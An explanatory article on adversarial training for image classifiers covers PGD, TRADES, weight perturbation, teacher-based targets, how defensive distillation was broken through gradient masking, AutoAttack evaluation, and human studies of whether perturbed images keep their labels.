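# Adversarial training with an oracle's or teacher's predictions as targets

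## Adversarial training and the choice of target

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. The classifier is a neural network that assigns an image a probability for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest probability. An attacker can often change that prediction by altering the pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Adversarial training generates these images during training and trains the network on them, usually with the original image's label as the correct answer.

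Some defences instead take the correct answer, wholly or partly, from an oracle, which can be a human, a second network, or a copy of the network being trained. The target is whatever the training loss pulls the network's output towards, either a single label or a set of probabilities. When the oracle is a network, it is called the teacher, and the network that trains on its answers is called the student.

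### The bound and the min-max objective

Training against small changes requires a numerical limit on their size. Most of this literature uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by the largest change it makes to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colour channels, so a perturbation bound ε of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8 at once. An image from CIFAR-10, the usual test set of small photographs in ten classes such as frog and truck, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, so the permitted images fill a 3,072-dimensional box centred on the original.

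Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation and f the network with weights θ. The loss L is normally the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label. The attacker searches the box for the image with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that make this loss as low as possible (the outer minimum).

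The inner problem has many local peaks, and training settles for an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

For example, suppose a pixel value is 120 in the original image, ε is 8 and the step size α is 2 (both on the 0 to 255 scale), and a random starting point inside the box has put the value at 127. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this value. If the gradient is positive, a brighter pixel raises the loss, so the attacker increases the value to 129. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so its size doesn't depend on the gradient's magnitude. Because 129 is 9 away from 120, more than ε allows, the projection Π brings it back to 128. If the gradient were negative, the value would go down to 125. The attacker updates all 3,072 values this way at once,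 then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats.

In PGD training, every batch of images goes through several such steps, and the network then gets an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images with their original labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a bound of 8. Their network had a clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images it classified correctly) of 87.3% and a robust accuracy (the share still correct under attack) of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture trained only on unperturbed images reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

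To check whether PGD was missing the worst images, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses lay close together, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four different attacks on it and lowered its robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Robust accuracy has since improved, but the gains took a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% under the same four attacks after training on 300 million synthetic images, when the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 100%.

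### TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong on the clean image, or it may be right there but have a decision boundary within ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into these two parts and gave each its own term in the loss, which they named TRADES:

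$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability vector is from another: KL(t‖p) is the sum over classes of t·ln(t/p), which is zero when the two agree and large when p gives little probability to a class that has a lot of it under t. The label y does not occur in the second term at all. It does not occur in the attack either, which looks for the image whose prediction diverges most from the prediction on the clean image. (At the clean image itself that divergence is zero and its gradient vanishes, so the attack starts from a tiny random offset.)

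The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Their larger published network had 53.08% accuracy under Croce and Hein's four attacks, nine points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Little of this lead seems to be due to the loss, since *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports 52.60% for PGD training on a network of the same size as the TRADES network, taken at its best checkpoint.

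The choice of checkpoint matters because adversarial training overfits badly. In the same paper, a network after 200 epochs of PGD training had a robust accuracy of 84% on its training images and 43% on test images, and the test figure had peaked at epoch 103. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the paper's remedy, adds a second attack, on the weights. After perturbing the images, the trainer computes the small change to the weights that most raises the loss over the whole batch, with the change in each layer limited to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights (0.5% in the main experiments). The trainer takes the gradient at the displaced weights, applies the update, and removes the displacement. This adds about 8% to training time. With AWP, the robust accuracy of TRADES rose from 53.08% to 56.17%, and its clean accuracy also rose slightly. *Robust Weight Perturbation for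 Adversarial Training* (2022) later traced the gain mainly to reduced overfitting, and found that large weight perturbations lower robustness. Since AWP combines with almost any loss, a comparison between two kinds of target is of little use if only one of them is trained with AWP.

### One answer for the whole box

PGD training assigns the label y to every image in the box around a training image. For the other images in the box, TRADES instead uses the model's prediction on the training image as the target, and penalises any difference from it. AWP shifts the weights but does not change the target. All three methods are therefore correct only if the right answer for the training image is also right for every other image in the box.

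An example from Zhang and colleagues shows this, though they use it to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every point correctly makes no errors on clean data, but its robust error is 100%, because a move of at most ε from any point reaches a strip with the other label. The classifier correctly changes its answer there, and the definition of robust error counts that change as a failure. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has a robust error of only 50%.

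For photographs, the assumption that an attacked image keeps its label is mostly reasonable at a bound of 8/255, though Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even there about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label. The assumption becomes less reasonable as the bound grows. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, show a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255, while the training target is still "frog". When they doubled the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9% for PGD training and from 80.5% to 75.3% for TRADES. They attributed the drop to the conflicting target. That is plausible, but the drop alone does not establish it, because the larger bound would be harder to defend against even if every label still held. Training at the larger bound also had mixed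 effects on robust accuracy at 16/255, which rose from 15.8% to 26.7% for PGD training but fell from 19.3% to 10.1% for TRADES.

Robust accuracy depends on the same assumption, because it compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the original label. A defence that correctly classified the image as a deer after the perturbation had turned the frog into one would be scored as wrong.

### Four choices

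The defences that replace the label differ a good deal in detail, but most of them fit one template:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \beta\, D\big(T(x_o),\; f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

T is the oracle, x_o is the image given to the oracle, and D is a loss between the oracle's output and the student's prediction on the perturbed image. Some methods drop the first term. The designer of such a defence must make four choices.

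1. Who the oracle is. Human answers come closest to the ideal, but nobody can collect them for millions of freshly perturbed images in the middle of training, so in practice a network stands in.
2. Which image the oracle is shown. An answer to the clean image is again one answer for the whole box, only a less absolute one. An answer to the perturbed image can change where the picture changes, but a teacher that the perturbation fools will pass its mistake on to the student.
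3. Which loss pulls the student towards the answer, and with what weight against the ordinary label.
4. What the attack maximises during training. This decides which images in the box the student ever trains on.

TRADES fits the template with the network as its own oracle, since the network's prediction on the clean image is the target for its prediction on the perturbed image. Both predictions depend on the same weights, so training can reduce the divergence between them either by correcting the prediction on the perturbed image or by making the prediction on the clean image less confident. A fixed teacher rules out the second option. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) contains an early version with a fixed teacher, in which a network trained only on unperturbed images supplies the targets for a TRADES loss on extra unlabeled images.

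| Method | Oracle | Image shown to the oracle | Loss on the perturbed image | What the attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | the people who labelled the data | clean | cross-entropy | cross-entropy with the label |
| TRADES | the network itself | clean | KL divergence | KL divergence from the clean prediction |
| TRADES on extra unlabelled images | a standard-trained network | clean | KL divergence | KL divergence from the teacher's prediction |

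### What a soft target changes

Suppose there are three classes, and the network outputs the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on a perturbed image whose label is class 1. The one-hot target (1, 0, 0) puts all the probability on the label, so the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, is the prediction minus the target, which is (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of class 1 and lowers the other two.

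Now let a teacher supply the soft label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a target that spreads its probability over several classes. The divergence KL(target‖prediction) is

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.236 - 0.139 + 0 = 0.097$$

and the gradient, again prediction minus target, is (−0.2, 0.2, 0). The push on class 1 is less than half as strong. By itself this matters little, because the weight β can make up for it: with β at 6 the gradient becomes (−1.2, 1.2, 0). But no weight changes the direction. The soft target leaves class 3 where it is and moves score only between classes 1 and 2, the two that the teacher and student disagree about.

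The two targets also differ in where their gradients vanish. The one-hot gradient vanishes only as the probability of class 1 approaches 1, which requires the gap between its score and the others to grow without limit. The soft-target gradient vanishes when the student predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the student overshoots to (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), the one-hot target still raises its confidence in class 1, whereas the soft target gives a gradient of (0.2, −0.12, −0.08) and lowers it. This is desirable when the perturbation has made the image ambiguous, but if the teacher's 0.7 is simply a mistake, the student learns that mistake.

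A teacher given the perturbed image can predict, for example, (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The gradient is then (0.2, −0.2, 0), the exact reverse of the earlier one, so training moves the student away from the original label, which a one-hot target on class 1 never does.

The order of the KL divergence's arguments varies between papers and slightly changes the loss and gradient. Addepalli and colleagues put the prediction first. In that order, the soft label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives a loss of 0.109 and a gradient of about (−0.223, 0.234, −0.011).

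### The attacks used in testing

Tests of these defences rely on a few standard attacks. Some of these attacks work without gradients, so they can help detect gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

- PGD takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient to raise the loss, and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it.
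- GAMA-PGD, from Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, runs PGD on the margin between the strongest wrong class and the correct one, plus a term, fading to zero during the run, for the distance between the outputs on the perturbed and the clean image.
- Square, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the output scores closer to an error, with no use of gradients.
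- RayS is another gradient-free search, and Addepalli and colleagues put the cost of both it and Square at 5,000 to 10,000 queries to the network.
- AutoAttack, the set of four that Croce and Hein assembled, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, a gradient attack that seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and Square, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 of them it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

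## Defensive distillation and how it was broken

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained a network on a teacher's soft labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of one attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Eight months later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, changed a few lines of that attack and succeeded 96.4% of the time. Most of the apparent protection had come from a rounding effect that hid the gradients from the attacker, and the teacher's answers had contributed little.

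### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities. Distillation adds a constant T, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An ordinary network has T = 1. At this temperature, the logits (4, 2, 0) give the probabilities (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). At T = 20 the same logits give (0.367, 0.332, 0.301), and as T grows further the three probabilities approach one third each. A higher temperature also makes the output less sensitive to changes in the logits. If the first logit rises by 0.1, the first probability rises by about 0.011 at T = 1 but only about 0.001 at T = 20.

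Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the ordinary labels, with a high temperature in its softmax.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at that temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on the same images and the soft labels, again at that temperature.
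4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the student to use.

Defensive distillation used no attacks during training. The student trained only on clean images labelled by the teacher, so its targets contained no information about how to classify perturbed images.

The case for the defence rested on the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel x:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = \frac{p_i}{T}\sum_l p_l\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x}\right)$$

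For fixed logits, a higher T shrinks this derivative, so a small change to the image moves the output less. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to retain this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they called for further formal analysis. They also pointed out that ideal training would make the student converge to the teacher, so the student would be exactly as easy to fool. They attributed the student's better results in practice to imperfect optimisation and finite data.

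Their test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step it picks the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class and sets them to an extreme value, stopping after at most 112 changes. They ran the attack on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each network, they took 100 test images and tried to get the network to assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts.

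| Training | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distillation, T = 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points at any temperature. Papernot and colleagues saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once along the sign of the gradient.

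The student trained at T = 1 also learned from a teacher's probabilities, but it was about as easy to fool as a network without distillation. This suggests that most of defensive distillation's effect came from raising the temperature. The result doesn't rule out a contribution from the soft labels, because a confident teacher's probabilities at T = 1 are close to one-hot.

### Why the attacks failed

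The derivative argument treats the logits as fixed, but training changes them. A student trained at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns logits about 100 times as large to match its targets, which cancels the factor 1/T. To output (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) at T = 100, for example, it needs logits such as (400, 200, 0). On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a student distilled at T = 100.

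At test time the temperature drops to 1 and the logits stay large. The second probability in the example is now e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the prediction rounds to exactly (1, 0, 0). The cross-entropy gradient at the logits (prediction minus label) is therefore (0, 0, 0). PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, which is now zero, so it never changes the image.

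Scaling the logits does not affect the vulnerability. The logits (400, 200, 0) and (4, 2, 0) rank the classes in the same order, and if one network's logits are always 100 times another's, any perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

Papernot and colleagues had recorded how small the gradients became. At T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother network. In hindsight, the tiny values look like numerical underflow, since they ran their computations in 32-bit arithmetic.

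JSMA has two versions, and both failed. Papernot and colleagues ran the version that uses the probabilities on distilled networks, where its gradients vanished. The other version uses the logits and fails instead because it gives every change in a logit the same importance. Raising the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the prediction, but it may lead the attack to reject a useful pixel, and larger logits make this problem worse.

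### How Carlini and Wagner removed the protection

In their first paper, Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by T before the softmax in the attacker's own calculation. In the example, (400, 200, 0) becomes (4, 2, 0) again, and the gradient with respect to the rescaled logits is (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016). With this and two small changes to how the attack selects pixels, it succeeded 96.4% of the time on MNIST against a student distilled at T = 100, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They warned that this comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

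A second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced the old attack altogether. To make the network predict a chosen class t, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The expression inside the outer maximum is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than t. The constant c weighs success against the size of the change, and κ sets how large a lead class t should have. Because this loss uses logits, it does not flatten when the softmax saturates. Carlini and Wagner compared it with six alternatives and found that the choice affected the success rate even on an ordinary MNIST network. Attacks using the logit difference reached a randomly chosen class every time, while attacks using the same difference between probabilities succeeded in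 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept pixel values in the valid range.

Against students distilled at T = 100, the new attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested, whether they minimised the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance or the ℓ∞ distance. These attacks have no fixed bound, so the size of the change matters as well as the success rate. On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ∞ change was 0.013 of the pixel range for ordinary networks and 0.023 for distilled ones, or roughly 3 and 6 on the 0 to 255 scale. Distillation may have added a little robustness on CIFAR-10, but a change of 6 is still within the bound of 8 that later work treats as standard. Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA's success rate again fell as the temperature rose, but the Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example their own attack found was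 almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second time without using the student's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. Carlini and Wagner used a high κ to make images that an undefended network misclassified by a wide margin, then passed those images to the distilled network. All of the images transferred at κ = 40, whereas a κ of about 20 had been enough between two undefended networks.

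Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed against distilled networks after the attacker divided the logits by T, but this failure did not make the defence secure. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up by the defence's creators, accepted that attackers could evade it, named transfer and gradient masking as its failure modes, and proposed a variant.

### What a test has to include

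Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven made the same mistake of relying on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two defences without masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

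"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes a different attack for each kind of gradient masking. If a defence contains a step without a usable derivative, the attacker runs that step normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. The corresponding attack on defensive distillation divides the logits by the temperature T. Testing a teacher-based defence therefore requires an attack adapted to its design. If the teacher still takes part in predictions after training, the attacker has to differentiate through the teacher too.

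Gradient attacks should use more than one loss, which can make them much stronger. Croce and Hein ran the same attack algorithm on 43 networks with two losses. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with a loss based on logit differences. Restarts are an easier precaution, and they help keep the search from getting stuck at a local maximum. Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack starts from several random points near the image for this reason.

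A query attack can be used to check whether a gradient attack is working. An attacker with the gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so if the query attack finds more adversarial examples, the gradient attack isn't working properly. On a distilled network, the tester would have to give the query attack the logits, because probabilities that the computer has rounded to (1, 0, 0) give it as little information as they give PGD.

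Carlini and Wagner advised designers of defenses to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network do not transfer to the defended one. When the defended network is a student, its teacher is an obvious second source of such examples, because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's answers and may well reproduce some of the teacher's errors.

The tester should also raise the perturbation bound until accuracy collapses. At a bound of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one answer, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. With no bound, accuracy should be zero. If measured accuracy levels off above these limits, the attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs of masking. The others are single-step attacks that beat iterative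 ones, query attacks that beat gradient attacks, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradients find none, and success rates that do not rise with the bound.

A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues allowed for this, but others came to treat the absence of the signs as sufficient proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to that practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs cannot provide a conclusive test.

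### What AutoAttack covers and what it misses

AutoAttack automates part of this. Its self-tuning PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. AutoAttack runs this algorithm once on the cross-entropy and then nine more times on a second loss, each time aiming at a different wrong class. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, also runs against nine target classes. Each of these runs takes 100 steps. Square runs once, with 5,000 queries.

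The second loss is a direct answer to the trick behind defensive distillation. In its untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where y is the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For (4, 2, 0) with class 1 correct, this is −2/4 = −0.5. For (400, 200, 0) it is −200/400, again −0.5, so inflating the logits has no effect on it. The problem was still current when Croce and Hein wrote. In a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD became effective once Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

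AutoAttack supplies several losses and a query attack, and its targeted runs partly replace restarts. Its nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. AutoAttack does not meet the other requirements. It tests one bound at a time, does not transfer examples from a teacher or any other network, and applies the same four attacks to every defence. If a defence breaks the gradients in some new way, AutoAttack has to rely on Square alone, its query attack, to find adversarial examples.

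Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, does not rely on it alone. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and showed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure, which can come from another attack.

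AutoAttack remains in use for teacher-based defences. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, trained a student on perturbed images with one robust and one standard-trained teacher. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of one version varied by nine points depending on the attack, with 60.9% against FGSM, 54.8% against PGD, 53.5% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 51.9% against AutoAttack. All four attacks are normally run on the student alone, so these figures don't measure its accuracy on images made to fool its teachers.

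## What people see in perturbed images

When researchers measure robust accuracy, they assume that a perturbed image keeps its original label. Two studies tested this assumption with human participants. On handwritten digits, where researchers use very large perturbation bounds, people often saw a different digit. On CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual bound of 8/255, people disagreed with the original label less often, but they still did so for more than a quarter of the attacked images that fooled one of the most robust networks available.

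### Too sensitive or too invariant

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes human judgement as a labelling oracle O. For any image, O returns either the true class or a "garbage" label ⊥, meaning that people could not sensibly assign a class. A person looking at a distorted digit might answer "3", "5" or "that isn't a digit". A classifier f should agree with O wherever O returns a class. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any image x* that an attacker has constructed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

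This definition is hard to use because it requires a human answer for every candidate image. Most research therefore relies on a substitute that leaves O out. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly, and a perturbed image x* within ε of it:

- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x), so the network's answer has changed.
- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) is a different class from O(x), so the picture has changed and the network's answer has not.

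PGD, AutoAttack and the other attacks described so far search only for sensitivity-based adversarial examples. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, counted a changed prediction as an adversarial example only if the oracle's label stayed the same. The 2020 definition drops that condition, so it has the same flaw as robust accuracy, which penalises a network for changing its prediction to match a change in the oracle's label.

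Increasing ε can reduce one of the two kinds of error but increase the other. Suppose the nearest image that people would label differently from x is at a distance of 0.35, while a harmless change, such as a greyer background, produces an image at a distance of 0.5. A network trained with ε = 0.3 may still misclassify the image with the greyer background. A network trained with ε = 0.5 learns to ignore the background change, but it also learns to give the image at 0.35 the same label as x, even though people would label it differently.

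A better measure of distance would remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. Their Lemma 4 states that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores ten images, one of each digit, would never make a mistake. A new image of a 3, for example, would always be closer to the stored 3 than to the other nine images. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 if the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 if it does not.

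Alignment is a strict requirement. Despite the lemma, a defender can do without it by choosing a bound so small that no image in the box changes its label. But such a small bound protects against few of the harmless changes, so the defender needs to know how large ε can be before people start to see something else.

### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues studied this on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks had become robust at large bounds. MNIST pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the common bounds were 0.3 and 0.4, or about 77 and 102 on the 0 to 255 scale.

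Jacobsen and colleagues use an example to explain how a network can withstand changes of this size. In it, a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. The rounding removes most perturbations, so the classifier is very robust under the ℓ∞ norm. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can draw a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on the black background. A person sees the stroke, but the classifier rounds it back to black. Two images that look like a 1 and a 4 to a person can therefore become identical after rounding.

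To produce such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest image of another chosen class, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. They then moved each pixel of the test digit towards that image by at most ε. The procedure uses no network, so the same images can test any classifier. A second version instead limited the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm) and altered about 26 of the 784 on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound.

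Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label that differed from the original. The evaluators were reliable on unmodified digits, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100 and by more than 90% on the other two.

| Perturbation | Made by | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
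| about 26 changed pixels | computer | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | computer | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | computer | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The difference between 37% and 88% at the same bound means the automated figures understate the problem. At ε = 0.4, a patient person can turn almost any digit into another, and the automated search misses most of these images.

A network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at that bound, but it never agreed with the new human label on the digits that people had relabelled after perturbations within the same bound. An undefended network agreed 33% of the time. Although this comparison used only about twenty images, the pattern held across the other robust networks and at ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with bounds from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training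 bound rose. Even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network.

The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved, for 87% of the MNIST test images, that no perturbation up to 0.4 could move its prediction away from the original label. On the 100 automated images at that bound, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human evaluators' labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, they matched the evaluators' labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. A network that never changed its answer would be expected to get these scores, because people relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label for every perturbation within the bound, so it also guarantees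 an error whenever such a perturbation turns the digit into another one.

### How excessive robustness escapes the test set

It is not obvious why a network with this fault still scores 99% on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with a small model of a dataset. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the true label. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the label in the world at large, but it nearly always matches the label in the dataset, because the people who assembled the data removed unusual cases. (The full model has further noisy features, which account for ordinary adversarial examples.)

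A classifier that uses only x₂ is almost always right on this dataset. It is also robust, because an attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.99 can never flip the sign of x₂. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 flips x₁ and with it the true label. Under that attack, the classifier's predictions never match the oracle's, although its measured robust accuracy stays close to 100%.

MNIST has features like x₂. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is fairly predictive of whether a digit is an 8, though it ought to reveal little about that, and it remains predictive under perturbations of 0.4. The test set can't show whether a network relies on this feature, because the test images went through the same selection as the training images. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made the networks' labels match people's more often, but the networks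 trained at large bounds still did worse than an undefended one.

These findings may not apply to photographs, since the MNIST bounds are about ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. The evidence on photographs that Tramèr and colleagues collected from other work also involved bounds larger than 8/255. At 16/255, a patterned perturbation can make a cat look like a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size makes no meaningful difference to a person. At 25/255, perturbations reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images.

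### Relabelling CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues studied images perturbed within the standard bound. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified these 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people also classified the clean versions.

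An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The rule accounts for lucky guesses, since someone who recognises nothing in the image will still pick the right class one time in ten. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

For 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and a majority of the people chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. The perturbations seem to have added features of birds, deer or dogs to the clean photographs. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

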